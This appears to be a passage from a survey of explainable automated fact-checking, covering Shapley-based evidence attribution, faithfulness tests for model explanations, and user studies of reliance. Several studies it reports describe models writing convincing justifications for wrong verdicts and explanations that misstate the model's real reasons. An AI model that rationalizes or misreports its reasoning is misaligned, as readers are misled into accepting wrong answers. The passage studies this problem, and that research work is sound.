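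SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a system is checking the windmill meme. E1 is the part of the quotation that the meme left out, and E2 is a study of energy payback times. These invented figures show the probability that the system gives to "refuted":

| Evidence the system receives | Probability of "refuted" |
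|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| E1 only | 0.80 |
| E2 only | 0.55 |
| E1 and E2 | 0.90 |

The contribution of E1 depends on when the system receives it. If E1 comes first, it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. If E2 is already there, E1 raises it from 0.55 to 0.90, a gain of 0.35. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

- E1: (0.40 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.375
- E2: (0.15 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.125

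These contributions and the starting value of 0.40 add up to 0.90, the probability with all the evidence. An explanation could tell readers that the missing part of the quotation counted three times as much as the study.

LIME fits a simple formula, a baseline plus a fixed amount for each piece of evidence, to the same kind of data. If all four rows count equally, LIME gives E1 and E2 the same contributions as above, but a baseline of 0.4125. The formula predicts 0.9125 for both pieces together, slightly more than the true 0.90, because it adds the same amount for each piece whether or not the other is present. In practice, LIME gives more weight to runs that are closer to the original input, so its scores can differ from SHAP's.

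### What the baseline includes

The method uses the same claim in every run, so it doesn't measure how a different claim would change the result. The 0.40 therefore can't be read as the effect of the claim's wording, even though only the claim remains when the evidence is removed.

The 0.40 could come from the model's stored knowledge of the meme, its reaction to the words "falls apart", a tendency to favour "refuted" when unsure, or an odd response to a prompt with no evidence. If the same model gave "refuted" a probability of 0.35 for almost any claim presented without evidence, this particular claim would account for only about 0.05 of the baseline. Bussotti and colleagues therefore call this baseline the "claim/baseline component" and warn against treating it as the claim's causal effect.

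A high baseline is still a useful warning. If a system gives "refuted" a probability of 0.85 without evidence and 0.90 with it, the cited sources hardly affected the verdict. The system could tell readers, for example, that it would probably have reached the same verdict without these sources.

### Five fact-checkers and four datasets

Bussotti and colleagues compared five systems. One was RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained to give verdicts. Another was GFCE, based on a 2020 system by Atanasova and colleagues that chose sentences and predicted a rating at the same time. The other three were prompted language models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claims came from FEVEROUS, AVeriTeC, SciFact (scientific claims) and FM2 (claims that players of an online game wrote to fool each other). They used FEVEROUS both with and without the "not enough information"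 label, giving five test settings.

They mixed irrelevant passages with the useful ones and tested whether each method could tell them apart. The prompted models listed the evidence they had found useful. SHAP and LIME scored each passage by how much it changed the output, and a cut-off chosen using 100 training claims divided the passages into useful and irrelevant.

SHAP was more accurate than LIME in 62% of comparisons. With GFCE, the two methods beat the system's own explanations in 13 of 15 comparisons, so GFCE's sentence selector missed information that its verdicts used. All the methods were better at recognising irrelevant passages than useful ones. In several cases, a simple count of shared words was about as accurate overall as the better methods, but it was usually much worse at finding the useful passages.

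Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate in four of the five settings, but the passages it picked as useful weren't necessarily the ones that affected its verdict. Contribution scores exist for only three of the five systems because running SHAP or LIME on Claude or GPT-4.1 mini would have taken hundreds of paid requests per claim.

More fundamentally, the test rewards a method for picking the passages that people consider useful, but a bad fact-checker may rely on irrelevant ones. If a model rejected a claim because of an unrelated sentence, an accurate contribution score would identify that sentence, and the test would count this as an error. Even a good explanation method therefore needs a sensible fact-checker to score well.

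The contribution scores themselves are more informative. Across the systems, useful passages generally contributed more on average than irrelevant ones when the verdict was "supported" or "refuted". There were large differences behind that average:

- **RoBERTa** relied on useful evidence to refute FEVEROUS claims when it had only two labels to choose from. When it chose "supported", only the baseline clearly differed from zero. It may have been treating claims as true unless something contradicted them.
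- **GFCE** was only weakly influenced by evidence. Even the strongest passage contributed at most about 0.2, on average, to a verdict of "supported" or "refuted".
- **Llama 3.1 70B** made more use of the evidence and spread its reliance over more passages. Its scores are rougher because they come from 100 runs per claim instead of 500.

On AVeriTeC, the dataset closest to the work of real fact-checkers, the baseline dominated for both RoBERTa and GFCE whatever the verdict. For these two systems, explanations that cite evidence would therefore have been most misleading on this dataset.

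Both systems also sometimes switched their verdict to "not enough information" because of a single passage. Bussotti and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since adding evidence shouldn't make a system less informed, and suspect that the systems had seen too few examples of that label. They may be right, but the switch can be sensible, for example when the passage states that a ministry has never published the figure in question.

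### Duplicates and combinations

Search results often repeat each other. Five news sites may carry the same press release, and a published fact-check may quote a study that also appears in the results. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for one question are likely to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic.

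Contribution scores are hard to interpret when passages overlap. In the next invented example, the middle column describes two copies of the same report, either of which refutes the claim on its own. The last column describes two passages that refute the claim only together, such as when one names Acme's founder and the other gives her birthplace.

| Probability of "refuted" | Two copies of a report | Two passages that work only together |
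|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E1 only | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| E2 only | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fall if one passage is removed | 0 | 0.50 |

The Shapley values are identical in the middle and last columns, but if E1 turned out to be false, the verdict would still hold only in the middle one. Removing one passage at a time distinguishes the two cases, but on its own it would suggest that neither copy of the report mattered. An explanation would have to give both measures, or say whether either source was enough on its own or the verdict needed both.

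Grouping duplicates before scoring would also help. Otherwise, five copies of a press release would each get a fifth of the credit, and a reader might overlook the statement that decided the verdict. Grouping them would also show that the five links amount to one source, which a fact-checker would want to know.

### The cost of scoring evidence

The number of subsets doubles with each extra passage of evidence. Eight passages have 256 subsets, which is manageable, but 20 have more than a million. SHAP and LIME sample subsets instead of testing them all. RoBERTa needed a few seconds for each explanation, while the larger models took tens of seconds even with fewer samples. A professional fact-checker might accept that delay for an important claim, but the computation would probably be too much for a platform checking thousands of posts an hour.

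Removing one passage at a time takes much less computation, since eight passages need only nine runs. A system could do this for every claim and run the full calculation only for verdicts that someone disputes.

Agents are harder to test because the evidence affects what they look for next. If an agent reads a page that mentions Hughes's book and then searches for the book, the page contributed to the verdict even if the agent never cites it. Removing the page from the final prompt would not reveal this contribution. Rerunning the search without the page would, but it would take many times as much computation, and the agent might search differently for unrelated reasons.

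### Claims with evidence on both sides

Bussotti and colleagues left out AVeriTeC claims labeled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" because none of their five systems could return that label. This removed 233 claims, or 6.5% of the data they considered, and they acknowledge that it may underrepresent claims with mixed evidence. These are the claims for which readers most need to know how each source affected the verdict, and the windmill meme would probably have been among them.

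The test of useful and irrelevant passages also uses only the size of each contribution, so a passage that pushes towards "supported" counts the same as one that pushes equally strongly towards "refuted". That is fine for detecting irrelevant material, but an explanation of a mixed claim has to show whether each passage counts for or against the claim.

A verdict of "conflicting evidence" also depends on a combination of passages, since neither the passage about poor sites nor the one about good sites creates a conflict by itself. Shapley values for that label might give each passage half the credit without showing that the two conflict. Scores for all the labels would be clearer, because they could show one passage raising the probability of "supported" and the other raising the probability of "refuted".

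## Does the explanation match how the model reached its verdict?

Most readers of an automated fact-check see a written justification, but its fluency is little evidence that it gives the model's real reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can't observe the process that produced its answer. It writes the explanation the same way it writes the answer, by generating likely text. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and models tend to produce what people expect to hear.

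In some systems, one model reaches the verdict and another explains it. In *TRACE* (2025), one model scores how reliable a statement is, and another receives the score and writes reasons for it. The developers tested the second model by changing the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and checking whether the reasons changed to match. A model that passes this test writes reasons to fit whatever score it receives. The thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), on misinformation, notes more generally that such justifications leave the model that predicts the verdict as opaque as before.

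*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested how readily a model defends a wrong verdict. It used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any order, so the researchers could set a wrong verdict in advance and have the model write a justification for it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In another 37%, it supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13%, with invented facts. When the researchers supplied corrupted justifications and let the model fill in only the verdict, the verdict depended strongly on them, although the model normally settled on a verdict within its first few steps.

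### Deleting the stated reason

A simple test of faithfulness is to delete the text an explanation marks as important and run the model again. Deng and colleagues did this with the sentences that models cited. A clear fall in the model's confidence suggests that the deleted text mattered to its verdict.

If the verdict stays the same after the cited evidence is deleted, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on stored knowledge, which would make the justification unfaithful. Or other evidence may have been enough by itself, in which case the justification gave one of two real reasons. Deletion can also leave text so odd that the model refuses to answer, and then the test can't show whether the original explanation was faithful.

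### Editing the input

Another test, which CLUE's developers also used, adds words to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues trained a helper model to insert words that would change another model's answer. If the answer changed and the new explanation didn't mention the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. On commonsense questions, the helper's insertions revealed unfaithful explanations for up to 46% of the examples. Combining them with random insertions raised the highest total to 59%.

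These figures depend on how hard the researchers search for a failure, so they don't measure the share of ordinary explanations that are unfaithful. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tries 20 insertions per example, and more attempts would probably find more failures.

An explanation that repeated the whole input could also pass the test, because it would mention every inserted word, but it wouldn't show which of them mattered. A model may also change its answer merely because the wording changed, as sometimes happens when a comma is removed. Pavlíček and colleagues found that some answers change even when identical requests are repeated. Researchers should therefore run the unedited input several times before they attribute a change to the edit.

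Atanasova and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checking whether the model gave the same answer. For the windmill claim, the new input might include only the three-year payback as evidence. If the model still answered "refuted", the stated reason would be sufficient for the verdict, though the model might have used a different reason the first time.

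All these tests compare outputs, since nobody knows the model's true reasoning process. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore suggest in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that they measure whether a model is consistent with itself. A consistent model could still misstate its reasons.

### Changing the reasoning or the model's knowledge

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can alter that reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The times come from Sun's thesis and are averages per question on a single A100, a powerful AI chip.

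| Measure | What the researchers do | What should happen if the reasoning is faithful | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off before it reaches the answer | The original answer becomes less likely | 0.04 seconds |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots | The original answer becomes less likely | 0.04 seconds |
| Adding a mistake | Put an error in one step and let the model write the rest | The original answer becomes less likely | 4 seconds |
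| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model write the rest | The answer stays the same | 5 seconds |
| CC-SHAP | Compare the input words that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer | The two sets match | 5 minutes |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the knowledge in one step, then repeat for each step | The answer changes | 20 minutes |

Each of the first four measures equals z − z′, where z is the model's score for its original answer, scaled against the other options, and z′ is the scaled score for that same answer after the change. If changing "three years" to "thirty years" in the windmill reasoning lowered the score for "refuted" from 0.8 to 0.3, the measure would be 0.5. Paraphrasing should give a result near zero.

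A large drop shows that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but the reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the answer. A small drop can mean that the answer did not depend on the reasoning, or that the model corrected the planted mistake. A fact-checking model should correct such mistakes, so this test can penalise a model for working properly.

Unlearning changes the model itself. Its score is the fraction of steps whose removal changes the answer. But a model with two good reasons for a verdict might keep the verdict after losing either one, and then score zero even if its explanation accurately gave both. The method also covers only knowledge that the model put into words. Sun and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for mathematics, because making a model forget a number can disrupt unrelated calculations. It could have a similar problem with claims about statistics.

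### Do the measures agree when models train on them?

Sun and colleagues built a framework called FaithMATE to test whether improving one measure improves the others. It generates several pieces of reasoning for each question, scores them on one measure, and picks the best and the worst. The model then learns either to imitate the best or to prefer the best to the worst. Afterwards, the researchers score the model on all six measures.

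The experiments used three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. CC-SHAP was too slow to use in training, so it served only as a check.

| Measure used in training | Measure checked afterwards | Cases in which the score improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first four | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The first four and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
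| One of the first four | Another of the first four | 96 of 144 |

The measures therefore overlap, but they aren't interchangeable. The clearest conflict was that training on adding a mistake worsened results on paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model that learns to react to changes in its reasoning also reacts to harmless ones.

Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more reliable training target. The counts support this only weakly, because the 47 of 55 excludes one imitation-trained model that did exceptionally badly on the logic questions. Including it gives 48 of 60, slightly worse than the 40 of 48 in the other direction. On the first four measures alone, training on unlearning helped in 36 of 48 cases. That is still somewhat better than training on one of the four and checking another, but training on unlearning takes far more computation.

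The improvements were also small. Imitation raised scores by 0.013 on average and preference training by 0.020, on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1. Even when Qwen2.5-7B was trained directly on unlearning, its unlearning score for the science questions rose only from 0.14 to 0.22. Accuracy rose by six to eight points on the science questions and hardly changed on the logic questions.

Much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning that fits the answer better. When asked for a good way to improve health, one model correctly chose a spa trip, but its reasoning was that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. After training, it made the same choice and cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health. The same change might prevent mismatches like the one over Labor Day, where the claim was labeled as supported even though the reasoning contradicted it. But even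 when the reasoning fits the answer, the model may have reached that answer some other way.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for faithfulness, so they could test whether the measures agree but not whether any of them is right. They did not test fact-checking, where a model must also handle conflicting or insufficient evidence.

### Scoring the text

Many studies score only the text of an explanation because this is quick and doesn't require access to the model. These scores can't measure faithfulness, and they aren't very good at measuring quality either.

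ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that an explanation shares with one written by a person. "Windmills at good sites generate more energy than they take to build" and "Windmills at good sites never generate more energy than they take to build" would score well against each other despite being contradictory. A sound explanation would score badly if it made a different point from the human one. In *RU22Fact* (2024), a study of claims about the war in Ukraine, GPT-3.5 scored best partly because it had written some of the reference explanations.

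Kotonya and Toni proposed checking logic instead in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020). They defined three properties:

- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence in the explanation implies the claim.
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence contradicts the claim.
- **Local coherence:** no two sentences contradict each other.

The definitions of global coherence fit true claims better than false ones, since a good explanation of a false claim has to contradict it. Kotonya and Toni made an exception for this case. Strong coherence is too strict even for true claims, because a sentence giving useful background seldom implies the claim by itself.

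Software usually checks these properties with an inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. *RU22Fact* found such models reliable for weak and local coherence but poor for strong coherence. *Tell Me Why* (2024), a study of public-health claims, suggests more caution about local coherence. The same explanations by the language model Vicuna-13B scored 7% for local coherence with one inference model and 44% with another. The study's automatic measures correlated only weakly with human ratings.

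*Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) extends the logical approach to explanations with more structure. In one example, the claim that a daffodil plant can live for more than two years is explained by the statements that daffodils are perennial and that perennials live for at least two years. An explanation is "weakly relevant" if a chain of reasoning connects every statement to the verdict, and "strongly relevant" if every statement connects to it directly. The daffodil explanation is weakly but not strongly relevant, because its first statement supports the verdict only through the second. Weak relevance seems the better standard for fact-checking, which often has to combine facts. Neither standard would reveal the small gap in the example, where "at least two years" doesn't quite establish "more than two".

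Kotonya and Toni also propose that an explanation for a confident verdict should answer every objection it contains. The rule is sensible, but a system can satisfy it by leaving objections out. The written justification for the tea-bag claim omitted the words "not all tea bags", so it had no objection to answer. They give no experimental results, so it is unclear how well their measures would match readers' judgements.

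Language models can rate explanations too, but they don't always agree with each other or with people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two models gave very similar ratings for trustworthiness (a correlation of 0.86), while a third model's ratings were unrelated to either. No model's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with those from a user study, though the highest correlations were about 0.5, which would be useful if they held up in a larger sample. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared model and human judges on explanations of how software classified iris flowers, and concluded that the models weren't ready to replace people. Newer models may be better judges, but researchers would have to compare their ratings with those of the explanations' intended readers.

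Human ratings also have limits. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may find technical language convincing where a doctor would spot the error.

### Can a reader spot the wrong answers?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the model's reasons. "Error verifiability" is how well a justification lets someone judge whether an answer is correct. A rater first judges an answer without its justification, and then a rater judges it with the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups and calculate how often the second judgement is right in each:

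| | Rater was right without the justification | Rater was wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is correct** | v_TP | v_FN |
| **The answer is wrong** | v_TN | v_FP |

The final score is the average of the four:

v_bal = ¼(v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time. But this rater would score 1 in both groups of correct answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, so v_bal would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

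Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. These are the results for four of them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

| Model | Answers correct | v_bal | Wrong answers caught after the rater had accepted them (v_FP) | Wrong answers still rejected after the rater had rejected them (v_TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 0.65 | 48% | 84% |
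| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.63 | 33% | 66% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.54 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.56 | 5% | 28% |

When raters doubted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 shown without a justification, they accepted it 72% of the time after seeing the justification. If readers of fact-checks behaved the same way, a justification would do the most harm when the verdict was wrong.

However, stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. They get the easy questions right, so their wrong answers tend to be on difficult ones. The raters were three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which may have lacked the knowledge to catch those errors. The raters could also write out some working before judging a bare answer, but not when they had the justification, which may explain part of the fall. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to the pattern,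 with 90% of its answers correct on competition mathematics and the highest v_bal of all seven models there.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse, but their detailed results don't support this for the process as a whole. In all eight comparisons between the raw and finished versions of two models, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13, mainly because raters got better at recognising correct answers. It sometimes fell during one stage, when the models learned from preferences between answers. On school mathematics, the share of accepted errors that raters caught in one model's answers dropped from 72% to 60% at that stage.

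The evidence from people is limited. Nineteen students judged answers to 40 mathematics problems. They were right 84% of the time without justifications and 81% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement between the students and the model raters was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is usually considered moderate, though Zhu and colleagues call it high. Nobody has shown that v_bal predicts how well people spot errors in fact-checks, where they can often open the sources.

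The results on improving justifications are more directly useful. Rewriting them in a simpler or more formal style, or as numbered steps, didn't reliably help and lowered v_bal on school mathematics. Adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident worked no better than adding them everywhere. Adding information did help. For mathematics, having a model compare the answer with alternatives and point out the disagreements raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For general knowledge, having a stronger model check each statement and mark the errors in the text raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

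An automated fact-checker could similarly mark statements that its sources don't support. But if a stronger model is available to check the justification, the system should probably also use it to check the verdict.

### Better foundations or more useful explanations?

Two position papers from 2026 draw different lessons from these problems. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers keep inventing explanation methods without first defining what an explanation should achieve. They used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users and 11% formally defined their goal. These last two groups may overlap. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by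 hand and agreed with 88% of them, so these figures are approximate.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and almost a quarter had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Yet about three-quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. People who found them useful may have been more likely to respond, and an explanation can seem helpful even when it is wrong.

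Deep learning advanced for years before anyone had a good theory of it, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research lacks the clear sign of progress that deep learning had, which was measurably more accurate predictions. The disagreements among faithfulness tests support them. Error verifiability might provide such a sign for one purpose, but only after much larger tests with people.

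Herrewijnen and colleagues put more weight on usefulness. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to examine, and having different models argue for and against. A fact-checker could read the case for "refuted" beside the case for "misleading" and decide between them. Neither text would have to describe what happened inside a model.

Their position is less consistent on faithfulness. They say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but also that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. If both are true, people could safely act on almost no explanation a model writes. Moshkovitz and colleagues sensibly allow that faithfulness may not matter to someone who only needs to decide whether to rely on a particular answer.

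The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both recommend testing explanations on the tasks people use them for. In fact-checking, faithfulness is essential when an explanation states what the system searched or relied on, but it matters much less when the explanation gives an argument that readers can check against published sources.

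## Do explanations help readers tell true claims from false ones?

Readers may be able to check an explanation against its sources, but only an experiment can show whether they do and whether checking improves their judgement. Researchers usually measure how often people judge a claim correctly (accuracy) or how often they accept the system's verdict (reliance). Many also ask people how helpful they found the explanation.

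These measures can give conflicting results. A reader who accepts every verdict from a fairly accurate system may judge more claims correctly than before but will miss all of the system's errors, so researchers have to look at correct and wrong verdicts separately. Helpfulness ratings can't replace either measure, because the same reader might still rate the explanations as very helpful.

### Early tests of highlights

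Lim (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking*, showed 180 Americans 12 political headlines, half true, with a "true" or "false" label from an automated fact-checker. One group of 30 saw only the label, and five other groups also saw an explanation. Three explanations scored the words of the headline, in the style of SHAP, LIME or attention weights, and the other two showed social media comments or extracts from news articles. All five were mock-ups, so the experiment tested how people respond to each format, not how well the methods work.

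People who saw only the label averaged 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 meant giving the right answer firmly. The SHAP-style display raised this to 3.49, and no other explanation made a significant difference. The attention-style display used the same word scores but averaged 3.21, perhaps because it showed words that suggested "true" and words that suggested "false" in the same colour. None of the explanations changed how willing people were to share the headlines. Even so, of the 133 people who left a usable comment about their explanation, 46 called the fact-checker useful and only nine said it wasn't.

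Warren and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that explanations can lead people to follow demonstrably wrong advice, but its design doesn't seem to support that. Lim measured agreement with the fact-checker by comparing people's answers with the truth about each headline, which works only if every label was correct. The experiment shows that one kind of display made people slightly more willing to accept a correct answer. Warren and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Rhema Linder and colleagues, in which highlights and examples had little effect on how accurately people judged claims.

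### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Written explanations have had much larger effects, both good and bad. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested 80 people in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 deliberately tricky claims from FM2. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages, while others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote from the same passages. The model's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

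People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw the explanation and 73% for those who saw the passages. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. The passages added up to almost 1,900 words, so most people must have skimmed them.

Splitting the claims by whether the model was right shows what the averages hide. These are the shares of claims that people judged correctly:

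| What people saw | Claims the model got right | Claims the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people accepted it about two-thirds of the time, which made them less accurate than if they had guessed at random. Overall, people who saw explanations were slightly less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every explanation.

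People who caught a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself. Such contradictions made up about 41% of the reasons people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. In one case, the model called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so their wrong explanations may be harder to catch.

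Giving readers arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but it also made them less accurate when the ordinary explanation would have been right. Their accuracy with both arguments, weighted by how often the model was right, comes to about 69%, lower than with either the explanation or the passages. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins among baseball managers. The argument for the claim repeated this ranking as if Wikipedia supported it, while the argument against it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who knows nothing about baseball can't tell from the two arguments which is right.

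Si and colleagues conclude that showing passages and an explanation together is no better than showing passages alone, but this may be too strong. With the same weighting, accuracy is about 77% for the combination and 73% for passages alone, and groups of 16 are too small to rule out a benefit of that size. However, the combination seemed to make people worse at spotting the model's errors than they were with passages alone. A fact-checking site might reasonably accept average accuracy a few points lower to avoid that.

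### The same problem with a newer model

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a larger experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. An AI model had filled in a table with facts from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, so that about 30% were wrong. They then asked 162 people to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. A third could consult the full article, a third saw three passages from it, and a third saw an AI explanation.

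| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The estimates follow from the first two rows and the 30% error rate. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but Irons and colleagues confirm that people given explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers. The explanations also got the highest usefulness rating.

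People in all three groups trusted the material they were shown about equally. But those who saw explanations trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who saw the full article. An explanation can therefore make a system seem more reliable even to people who don't find the explanation especially trustworthy.

This effect was probably stronger because the researchers told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so accepting the explanation was not especially careless. Explanations from a model that was free to disagree would probably do less harm. The result applies more directly to systems that reach a verdict first and then have a model defend it, as DS@GT's article writer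 did.

However, people who saw the passages rejected about one in six correct answers, probably because three passages didn't always contain enough to confirm a list or a summary. For a fact-checker, this is usually safer than accepting a wrong answer, since the reader can look further.

Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, which found that people benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become less alert when it also recommends a decision. The results of Si and colleagues fit this pattern too. The pattern suggests showing readers the evidence without a verdict, although giving a verdict is part of a fact-checker's job.

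### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested that idea in more detail in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had people check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and given a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed nine groups different parts of this output and showed a tenth group none of it. Each group had about 72 people. Everyone could also search the web, which made the task more realistic than reading a fixed set of passages.

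The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant judged 60.5% of them correctly, and people without help judged 69.3% correctly. Search results with selected quotations raised human accuracy to 73.3%. No other form of help made a significant difference overall.

When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people who saw only search results and quotations judged claims correctly 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the quotations did no measurable harm. A model can draw the wrong conclusion from a good passage, and that passage may still lead a person to the right answer.

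Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues also tried showing two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This neither helped nor hurt, and they suspect that people ignored the outputs.

The benefit of evidence alone is uncertain. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the result for evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant under a strict correction for nine comparisons. When they repeated the test later with people from the same pool, evidence no longer made a detectable difference. By then, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and they conclude that people had improved enough not to need the help.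 That is plausible, but the first result may also have been partly due to chance.

The harm from showing everything is better established. In the later test, people who saw the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence score did significantly worse than people without help. But the test used sentences that were difficult for the assistant, so its verdicts may not mislead people on easy ones.

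The assistant alone was right about 87.7% of all the sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers kept its verdicts for the sentences it was confident about and used a majority vote of people with evidence for the rest. This may be the most practical result, because a newsroom could divide its work in a similar way, although it would need several people to check each difficult claim.

### An experiment with 208 people

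The Copenhagen experiment that included the windmill claim is the most direct test of explanations in fact-checking. Warren and colleagues recruited 208 native English speakers online and showed each of them eight claims from DRUID. Half of the system's verdicts were correct. Half of the correct verdicts and half of the wrong ones came with a certainty score above 50%. The table shows the claims, with the system's verdict in brackets.

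| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdict** | Most Americans and most gun owners support background checks for all gun buyers (true) | A scone can contain a third of a day's recommended calories (true) |
| | A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas (false) | A windmill might never repay the energy used to build it (false) |
| **Wrong verdict** | All tea bags contain harmful microplastics (true) | Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020 (true) |
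| | Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded parts of Northern Ireland (false) | The economy is the top issue for college students (false) |

Every participant saw the verdict and the certainty score, and could click two boxes to read the evidence. Seventy also saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which the researchers produced with CLUE. Another 69 also saw a written justification of the verdict, and the remaining 69 also saw a sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

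The researchers originally planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions, people often answered by reading the evidence and ignoring the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to "use AI prediction" or "do more research", and set a limit of five minutes per claim. This drew attention back to the AI, but the experiment then measured whether people relied on it rather than how accurately they judged the claims. Someone who chose more research may have spotted an error or may just have been unsure.

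| | Everyone | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 73.4% | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.7% | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 64% | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 67.8% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 51.8% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
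| Helpfulness of the explanation, from 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

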